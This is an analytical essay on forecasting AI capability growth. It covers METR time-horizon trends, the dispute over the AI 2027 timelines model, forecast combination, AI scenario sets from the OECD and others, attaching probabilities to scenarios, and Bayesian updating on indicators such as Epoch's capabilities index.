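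The right period depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Alternatively, the faster pace may last. METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limitations, puts growth since METR's first paper at about sixfold in nine months. Over nine months, the long-run 196-day rule gives a factor of 2.6, the 131-day rule 4.3 and the 89-day rule 8.5. The long-run rule therefore looks too slow for that period, but this doesn't independently test the other two rules because they rest partly on the same models.

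All three dates also assume exponential growth. METR defends that choice on its tracker, reporting that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve because the series shows no slowdown and because small changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. The second reason is a good one for not forecasting the ceiling from the data, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

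*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis with newer models, finds that four shapes fit equally well. Two of them are a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, and a quadratic, which bends upwards. With the straight line, the 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With the quadratic, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032, most of which is earlier than June 2031. The equal fit is compatible with METR's result against the hyperbola, since a gently bending curve can stay much closer to a straight line than a hyperbola does.

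Others see the series bending towards a slowdown instead. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a logistic curve and proposes that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, while new reasoning abilities kept overall performance rising for a time. Its fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so the few longest horizons dominate the result. The fit is meant to locate the inflection point, not to forecast accurately. METR's corrected horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is about 12 hours, more than twice the figure for Opus 4.5. The estimate is very imprecise, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

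### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known argument about curve shapes in AI forecasting concerns AI 2027, a narrative forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supplied its main estimates of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of their model and its code.

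The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's 80% time horizon. It gave about 40% probability to an exponential and another 40% to a superexponential curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling, from 15 to 30 minutes, took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 months, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

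However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

which is a hyperbola, the same form as the 1960 population equation. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months even if it starts at a nanosecond. The critique describes how one reader changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

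titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity can be a fair approximation over a short period, and that the forecasters used this one only up to a threshold. The objection was that nothing in the data or the supporting arguments singled it out. The 10% figure had no uncertainty attached, though it was among the most influential numbers in the model. To show how little the data settled, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's series, each with three adjustable parameters. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

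The "exponential" branch was not strictly exponential either, because the model sped up every branch to account for AI systems helping with AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI assistance was between 3% and 30%. This criticism is stronger than the one about curve shapes because it checks the model against what its makers already believed about the past.

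The model's other version began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the scores with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human performance. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off close to the scores of the time. However, the simulation didn't directly use the dates from the logistic curve. It used the forecasters' own estimates of when the benchmark would be saturated.

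Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on AI 2027. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path, and withdrew one argument for superexponential growth. They also argued that a ceiling of 0.5 on RE-Bench made no sense when known solutions already scored 1.0. This is fair, and it shows why a forecaster needs outside knowledge to fit a logistic curve early on.

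They conceded that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, but defended including acceleration. They argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. They also thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to omit it for lack of data. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, with a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Even without built-in acceleration, they put the chance by that date above 10%.

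METR's data did not support that particular curve, and 40% was a lot of probability to give it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which is otherwise sympathetic to fast progress, also finds that METR's measure does not yet provide good support for superexponential growth. But a plain exponential assumes that the acceleration is exactly zero, and a record this short can't establish that either.

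The AI Futures Project's later AI Futures Model makes this assumption easier to see and change. It replaces the choice between separate curves with a parameter, d, that sets how much harder or easier each doubling gets. A value below 1 gives superexponential growth, 1 gives exponential growth and anything above 1 gives slower growth. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post that tried out the settings, reports that raising d from its default of 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With parameters chosen to reproduce a 2027 arrival, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves the date from December 2027 to November 2034.

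A simplified calculation shows where this sensitivity comes from. If each doubling takes d times as much effort as the last, the total effort for an unlimited number of doublings is 1/(1 − d) times the effort of the first. That total is about 6.7 times when d is 0.85, 12.5 times when d is 0.92, and infinite when d is 1. The new model therefore makes the disputed assumption clearer but doesn't resolve the dispute.

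### Keeping several models at once

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can average them into a mixture. If model k has weight wₖ, a mean arrival date μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and the weighted average of the dates is μ̄, then the variance of the mixture is

Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, which ordinary error bars cover. The second is the disagreement between the models, which a single-model forecast sets to zero.

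Suppose a forecaster gives half the weight to METR's doubling time of 131 days and a quarter to each of its other two, with a standard deviation of three months around the date each one implies. The uncertainty within the models contributes 9 months squared to the variance, and the disagreement between them contributes about 39. The standard deviation of the mixture is about seven months, more than twice that of any one model. The weights are invented, but the disagreement would account for the bulk of the variance under most reasonable choices.

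Some forecasters do something similar informally. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* starts from the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and then adjusts the figure because growth might have become faster. With a stated mixture, other people can see the size of such an adjustment and replace the weights with their own.

Data can improve the weights through Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's earlier weight by the probability the model gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This helps little when the models fit equally well, because every weight is multiplied by about the same number. Someone who gave superexponential growth a 40% weight before seeing METR's series would still give it about 40% afterwards. The original AI 2027 model was a mixture, so much of the disagreement with titotal was about weights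 that the data could not yet determine.

### When combining forecasts helps

The case for combining forecasts also rests on their record. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, took two sets of forecasts of airline passenger traffic and found that a weighted average could have a smaller mean squared error than either set. If the two errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, and the first forecast has weight w, the variance of the combined error is

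w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

For two equally accurate forecasts with equal weights, this comes to σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so the average does better than either forecast on this measure unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

Much larger tests have had similar results. In 2018 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 100,000 time series, mostly from business, economics and demography. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mainly statistical forecasts. The winning method combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network and was almost 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, itself a simple average of three smoothing methods.

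This is good evidence for averaging in general, but weaker evidence for averaging long-range technology forecasts. M4's forecasts for yearly series went no more than six years ahead, and its results are averages over thousands of series. Bates and Granger's result concerns averages of single-value forecasts. A mixture of distributions instead keeps the separate possibilities, which matters if they call for different plans.

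The larger limitation is shared error. For n equally accurate forecasts whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the average has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging three forecasts cuts the standard deviation of the error by 42% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging more forecasts would cut it by at most 11%.

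Averaging the hyperbolic and exponential population curves works for 2000 but not for 2020. For 2000, the average is 6.0 billion, which is within about 3% of the UN estimate and closer than either curve alone, because one was too high and the other too low. For 2020, the average is 16.7 billion, about twice the true population, because one curve was so far off that averaging still left a large error.

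METR's three dates have more in common than those curves did. They use the same tasks and the same starting horizon, so if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 170 minutes instead of 320, all three are three to six months too early. All three also depend on growth continuing at a constant rate, so no weighting of them allows for a stall. To allow for one, a forecaster has to add a separate model and use evidence from outside the series, such as the supply of chips or money, to judge how likely it is.

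## Building a set of scenarios

To build a set of scenarios, a planner identifies what might cause a stall or a speed-up and works out what would follow. There is no standard procedure. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists 23 variations in eight families, from unaided judgement to computer models. The most common is a grid with two axes, which goes back to Wack's work at Shell.

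### From a question to a set of paths

The planner first chooses a question that bears on a decision and has a date. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) asked what the most capable AI systems could do by mid-2030, so that governments could prepare. A labour ministry planning retraining would also have to ask about AI adoption.

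The next step is to list the drivers, the forces that could change the answer. Hobbs and colleagues list the gains from training larger models, the supply of computing power and data, new algorithms, the use of AI in AI development, and social factors such as regulation and investment. They drew these from published research and interviews with nine experts.

The planner then separates what is settled from what is uncertain. Wack called the settled part "predetermined elements" and gave the example of a flood on the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen upstream, people downstream can expect high water within days. Chip supply for AI is similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a chip factory takes three to five years to build, so a factory not started by the end of 2027 is unlikely to add any chips before 2031. Every scenario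 should include that delay. Whether companies will keep paying for larger training runs is uncertain, so it should differ between scenarios.

The planner picks two uncertain drivers that matter greatly to the question and don't depend much on each other. Each becomes an axis with two extremes, and the four corners of the grid become four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses the speed of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce as its axes. In the scenario it calls Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially, workers are widely prepared, and businesses shift to an economy centred on AI.

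A corner only describes the world in the target year, so the planner also has to write out the events that lead there from the present and what causes them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote its AI scenarios year by year. Some of them share the same opening and split only when a particular event happens. These branching points are a natural place to look for indicators.

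Finally, the planner checks whether the parts of each scenario can be true together. For example, if AI investment collapses in a scenario while training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the planner has to explain who pays for them. The planner often has to return to an earlier step after finding that two drivers that looked independent are linked.

### What two axes leave out

A two-axis grid covers only two drivers. If each driver has two possible outcomes, n drivers give 2ⁿ combinations, so two drivers give 4 and nine give 512. Morphological analysis is the general method for more drivers. The planner lists each driver's possible outcomes in a column and builds a scenario by taking one outcome from each column. Bishop and colleagues treat the two-axis grid as a special case of this method, and think it is very hard to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions.

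The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis. Its team began with 25 drivers and cut them to nine, mainly by dropping those that were causes or consequences of others. They treated each driver as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits on AI development. They then listed every combination of answers and discarded any that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not otherwise become a high enough national security priority.

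The team describes four such exclusions. Three rule out a pair of outcomes and one rules out a triple, and together they reduce 512 combinations to 210. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories, using its own judgement of which differences mattered. The scenarios therefore depend mostly on judgement, although the method looks mechanical. One exclusion removes a case the team considered plausible, in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse. The team left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers.

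A grid also makes its four corners look equally likely, even when the axes are linked and they aren't. Suppose fast AI progress and a well-prepared workforce each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, every corner has a 25% chance. If they have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because visible progress pushes people to retrain, the corners where both happen or neither happens have a 40% chance each, and the other two have 10% each.

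The grid also omits timing, since a corner describes where things stand in 2030 and not whether progress was steady or came in a burst that ended in 2027. And any driver that isn't an axis either stays fixed or varies without the reader noticing. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* deals with this by grouping five scenarios under three rates of technical progress and distinguishing those within each group by other uncertainties, such as global cooperation. This gives readers more to remember, which is probably why the grid remains so popular.

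### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues include a version of them in the *International AI Safety Report*. The scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress after 2025. To make them concrete, Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's 50% time horizons and applied a different growth rule in each scenario.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Growth rule | Software time horizon, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
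|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of some hours, unreliably and with much human support | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants on well-defined tasks of hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Doubling time stays the same, about seven months for software | 24 days | Moore's law |
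| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive work | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Progress stalls if larger models and more training in reasoning stop bringing gains and no advance as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, takes their place. A collapse in investment or a restrictive policy could also stall progress. Hobbs and colleagues' main argument against this scenario is that some new algorithms are likely to appear. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, and a complete stall would require this improvement to nearly stop too.

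In the slow scenario, the same limits apply only partly. Systems trained to reason remain much better at mathematics and programming than at other work, and investors who see weaker returns invest less. Investment matters a great deal because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much computing power as the last. For progress to continue at its recent pace, the supply of chips, data and energy has to keep growing, and developers have to overcome many current weaknesses, such as systems' inability to keep learning after release. Bengio and colleagues judge that computing power for the largest models could keep growing at its recent rate until about 2030, if investment continues.

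In the accelerating scenario, AI systems also contribute more and more to building their successors. Hobbs and colleagues had mixed evidence on this. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks, while in another trial the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%. Those trials tested tools from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of what current systems contribute.

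Given its growth rules, this set is much like a trend model, with one trend and four assumptions about how its doubling time changes. The rules also make it possible to check the numbers, starting from the 2-hour horizon that the stall figure implies. If that horizon doubles every seven months from autumn 2025, it reaches about 565 hours by mid-2030, which is 24 days only if a day has 24 working hours. At eight hours a day, it is 71 days, or more than three months of full-time work. "Progress continues" is therefore a more dramatic scenario than the table suggests.

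"Over a month" is even less precise. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, there are about 16 doublings by mid-2030, and the horizon exceeds 60 years of full-time work. The curve becomes infinite in 2031. titotal criticised the same 10% assumption in the AI 2027 timelines model. It is less of a problem here because Hobbs and colleagues use it to illustrate one scenario and don't claim to have measured it.

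The stall figure was out of date before publication. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in between, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes by METR's January estimate, and its horizon stays above 4 hours even after the largest correction METR later described. A stall could still happen, but it would now leave AI at a higher level than the one described to governments. Hobbs and colleagues also mention that progress could be rapid through 2027 and then plateau.

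Another weakness is that all four scenarios lie along a single scale. Wack advised planners not to offer three scenarios that differ on one dimension, because managers take the middle one as the forecast. Four scenarios have no single middle, but the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something like the two central ones, and a reader could easily settle on those too. The scale also combines causes that call for different responses. If a government's own regulation stalled AI progress, it could change the rules to get more, but that would not help if technical limits caused the stall.

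Hobbs and colleagues partly make up for this with eight variations in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", systems become more creative and better at judging their own work but remain poor at learning and memory. In "Digital-Only AI", they become very capable at computer tasks while robots lag behind.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. The middle three depend as much on who controls AI and how governments behave as on technical progress. In one Plateau ending, a very large training run in 2027 brings disappointing gains and developers can no longer justify another. In the other, the run does better, but cyber incidents hold progress back. Both endings could count as slow progress on the OECD's scale, though a government would prepare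 for them quite differently. The centre's scenarios are better suited than the OECD's to questions about security and treaties, but less suited to questions about what AI will be able to do.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Neither set comes with probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say the uncertainty is too great to assign them. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Planners in Wack's tradition at Shell reason similarly. They want managers to work through each scenario, and a manager who hears that one has a 10% chance may stop reading.

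The best-known dispute over publishing scenarios without probabilities concerned climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, but declined to say which were more likely. A team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic had produced them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that governments need to know how likely severe warming is when they decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and that if the people who built the scenarios won't estimate this, less knowledgeable users will. The obvious shortcut for those users is to treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

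Assuming equal probabilities gives arbitrary answers. The 40 scenarios fell into four families with 17, 6, 9 and 8 members. The largest family gets 42.5% of the probability if every scenario has equal weight, but 25% if every family does. The difference reflects only how many versions of each family the modelling teams happened to write.

Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, whereas the social and economic history of a century happens only once. Population, income and technology also depend on one another, so nobody can estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would conceal the uncertainty. Probabilities are also hard to assign because emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, including choices made in response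 to the forecast.

These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but governments still need rough ones. A government that spends more on preparing for one scenario than for another has already judged their likelihood and harm, even if it hasn't written the judgement down. The point about future choices is strongest for the government's own decisions, which it can handle by asking for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of high emissions if it adopts no new climate policy. For events outside its control, such as a collapse in AI investment abroad, an ordinary probability makes sense.

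Planners also have methods for keeping such judgements consistent. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how the probability of each event depends on the others. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance of a severe chip shortage, a 50% chance that AI progress stalls if there is one, and a 10% chance that it stalls otherwise. The overall chance of a stall must then be

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 26%.

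An expert who also puts the chance of a stall at 40% has contradicted themselves and needs to change at least one number. Bishop and colleagues describe software that makes these adjustments and then ranks the scenarios by probability.

Hobbs and colleagues say that the OECD's four scenarios don't cover every possible outcome. If so, forecasters can't give them probabilities that add up to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, avoided this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel by describing slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asking which description would best match reality. Progress even faster than the rapid description would therefore still count as rapid.

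According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert assigned 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not have transformative effects.

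These percentages are not quite probabilities because, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out, the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose everyone were certain that the final vote would be 60% moderate, 23% rapid and 17% slow. The average answer for rapid would be 23%, although nobody thought it had any chance of winning the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP* says it agreed to add the missing qualification that the scenarios are only best matches.

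The answers do show that the panel took all three cases seriously. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. These correspond to the two terms in the variance of a mixture. Relying on a single expert would therefore miss about half of the spread on these questions.

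Other surveys have asked people to estimate parts of a scenario. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute wrote four scenarios for 2030 and then held a workshop to forecast specific questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the results as authoritative.

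### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Psychologists have found two reasons why thinking through several scenarios could make people's judgement worse, although planners often claim that it makes judgement better.

The first is the conjunction fallacy. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, but a good story can make the combination seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group was given a cause for the suspension, and estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47%, over three times as high, for the invasion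 followed by the suspension.

Every scenario that describes a path to an outcome depends on a series of steps all happening. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Adding details therefore makes a story less likely to be true, even though it also makes the story easier to picture.

Dividing a category into parts can cause a related error called the unpacking effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their averages added to 73%. Naming specific causes brought to mind possibilities that the single category had not.

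People also overlook whatever a list omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. With a full diagram, people assigned about 8% to "all other problems". Removing several large branches should have raised that share to about 47%, but people who saw the shortened diagram gave it only 14%. A set of AI scenarios could likewise lead readers to underestimate the likelihood of futures it omits.

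Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political forecasts, tested scenario exercises and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one exercise, he asked specialists and non-specialists about the future of Canada at a time when Quebec might secede. Some gave probabilities without any scenarios. Others first worked through scenarios in which Canada held together, scenarios in which it broke up, or both. Imagining the outcomes in detail made them seem more likely, and people who had considered the full range gave probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that added up to well over 100%. Tetlock found similar problems in an exercise on Japan.

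The exercise most affected those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had been the better forecasters. The "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, were more likely to dismiss scenarios that didn't suit it. Canada stayed together, so the inflated chances of a breakup made the forecasts less accurate. But this is only one outcome, and it was close. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so it wasn't foolish for a forecaster to take secession seriously.

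Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't fully correct them. Suppose a forecaster starts with 70% for continued AI progress, 20% for a slowdown and 10% for a stall, and a scenario exercise adds 20 points to each, for a total of 160%. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 56%, 25% and 19%, and the chance of a stall has almost doubled without any new evidence.

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, reported more favourable results in 1993 from experiments in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Working with scenarios generally led the students to widen their ranges, although scenarios they found too extreme could lead them to narrow their ranges instead. Widening would tend to help, since people's ranges are usually too narrow, but it would hurt someone whose ranges were already wide enough. The experiments also don't establish that the wider ranges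 were the right width.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with more traditional planning tools in a 2013 experiment on management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. It also improved decision quality by their measure. The students didn't make forecasts that could be checked against later events.

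These results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Scenarios seem to loosen people's attachment to one view, which helps when that view is too narrow and they need to consider a decision from several sides. It also leads them to assign more probability to unlikely outcomes, which makes their forecasts less accurate. I would give Tetlock's result more weight on prediction, since only he compared the judgements with what happened. A sensible precaution is to record probabilities before and after the scenario exercise and to ask for a reason for any large change.

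### When a set covers everything

A sceptic can object that a set of scenarios covering every outcome has no predictive value. The OECD's set runs from a plateau at about the 2025 level to systems that surpass people, with superintelligence as a variation. Whatever AI is like in 2030, somebody will be able to find a scenario that resembles it. Because Hobbs and colleagues say the set isn't exhaustive, even an outcome outside it wouldn't prove them wrong.

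Planners reply that the set is meant to test plans, not to predict, so it should cover as wide a range of futures as possible. Officials can discover today that a retraining programme works only if progress continues at its present rate, even though they don't know which scenario will occur. The scenarios also connect causes to results, so when something unexpected happens, officials have already thought about what it might lead to.

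That is a reasonable defence of scenarios as a planning tool, but planners who accept it give up any claim to forecasting skill. They can't later count the closest scenario as a successful prediction, as admirers of Shell's work in the 1970s often do. To claim skill, they would have to assign each scenario a weight in advance.

Even a set of scenarios without weights can contain predictions, in the parts that are the same in every scenario. Wack relied heavily on these. He thought that much of the change in the oil market was predetermined, because the exporting countries had good reasons to limit production and demand was still rising. If planners assume in every AI scenario that new chip factories take at least three years to build, and a company builds one in 18 months, they will need to revise every scenario.

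## Using indicators to shift weight between scenarios

Once a planner has given each scenario a weight, a new reading of an indicator can change the weights. The size of the change depends on how much the likelihood of that reading differs between scenarios.

### How one observation changes the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. For two scenarios A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

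The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

In an invented example, a forecaster has three scenarios for how fast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise. The index is a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many AI benchmarks. The best score rises 5 points a year in a stall, 15 if the trend continues and 25 in an acceleration. In each scenario, the measured rise varies around that value with a standard deviation of 4 points. After a year, the measured rise is 16 points.

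The likelihood of a reading x in a scenario with mean μ and standard deviation σ is proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²). The table applies Bayes' rule to all three weights.

| Scenario | Weight before | Likelihood of 16 | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 20% | 0.023 | 0.005 | 1% |
| Trend | 50% | 0.969 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Acceleration | 30% | 0.080 | 0.024 | 5% |

The likelihood ratio for trend against acceleration is about 12, so odds of 5 to 3 become about 20 to 1. A reading of 20 points, halfway between the two scenarios, would favour neither. Each point away from 20 changes the odds by a factor of e^(10/16), or 1.87.

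Real readings have been close to 16. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Either figure would leave the trend scenario in the example with 93% to 96% of the weight. But this isn't a successful prediction, because anyone who picks 15 points for the trend today already knows the recent pace.

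The calculation also assumes that one of the scenarios is right. If the index rose by 40 points, the acceleration scenario would get nearly all the weight, even though a reading that high had only about a 1 in 11,000 chance under that scenario. A forecaster should therefore check whether the reading was reasonably likely under any of the scenarios. If it wasn't, the set probably needs another scenario.

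### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator has a high likelihood ratio and arrives early enough to act on, but these requirements often conflict. If the error in the measured yearly growth rate comes from noise in the first and last scores, measuring over six months instead of a year doubles that error from 4 points to 8. A reading of 16 would then leave the trend with 68% of the weight, acceleration with 22% and the stall with 11%. The forecaster gets an answer six months sooner but learns much less from it.

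The forecaster should also choose the threshold in advance. Suppose an alarm goes off if the index rises by more than 20 points in a year. The alarm has an 89% chance of going off in the acceleration scenario and an 11% chance if the trend continues, so the likelihood ratio is about 8.5. With five independent indicators like this one, the chance of at least one false alarm if the trend continues is 43%. Someone who checks all five afterwards and reports only the alarm would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

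A threshold discards information. A rise of 20.1 points crosses the threshold, even though the exact figure hardly favours acceleration. But a threshold lets people who disagree about AI agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, so it works best alongside the exact reading.

Indicators need to be hard to game because companies compete on many of them. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the model the company released. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of reaching some score in the acceleration scenario and a 10% chance if the trend continues, a ratio of 9. If there is also a 30% chance that the company will reach the score by training for the test, whatever its model can do, the probabilities become 93% and 37%, and the ratio drops to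 2.5.

As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, whereas one degree Celsius is the same difference at any temperature. A rise from 150 to 160 on Epoch's index may therefore be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 130 to 140. Forecasters can still use Bayes' rule if they state how likely each index reading is under each scenario, but it is hard to work out how many points a scenario of faster progress implies.

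### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who follows several indicators can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the indicators are independent within each scenario. Suppose the index rises by 21 points, which slightly favours acceleration. Starting from the same weights, this raises the weight on acceleration from 30% to 53%. The forecaster then finds two more indicators that also imply 21 points a year. Multiplying all three ratios raises the weight to 80%.

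If the errors in the three indicators have a correlation of 0.9, the correct figure is about 54%. The second and third indicators mostly repeat the error in the first. For n equally reliable indicators that agree, with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the evidence is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent indicators. At a correlation of 0.9, three indicators are worth 1.07, and a hundred are worth only 1.11.

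Some of the best-known AI indicators overlap about this much. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. METR's original chart shows the same pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who already knows the index therefore learns little from the chart about whether progress is speeding up.

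Evidence about ordinary work overlaps less with either measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. This result doesn't contradict the index, which largely leaves out this kind of work.

### Ways of choosing what to watch

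In 2010 the National Research Council proposed a "persistent" forecasting system, one that runs continuously instead of producing a single report. The Council wanted forecasters to consider unlikely, extreme outcomes, which existing methods generally failed to predict. In its *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), experts rank alternative futures by impact as well as likelihood. They then draw a roadmap of events leading from the present to each important future, and analysts compare what happens with the roadmap.

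A roadmap shows what to expect if a given future is coming. The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the same events are if that future isn't coming. A very large training run would be expected before an acceleration, but it also occurs in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, where the results disappoint. Analysts would therefore be wrong to count the run as progress towards an acceleration.

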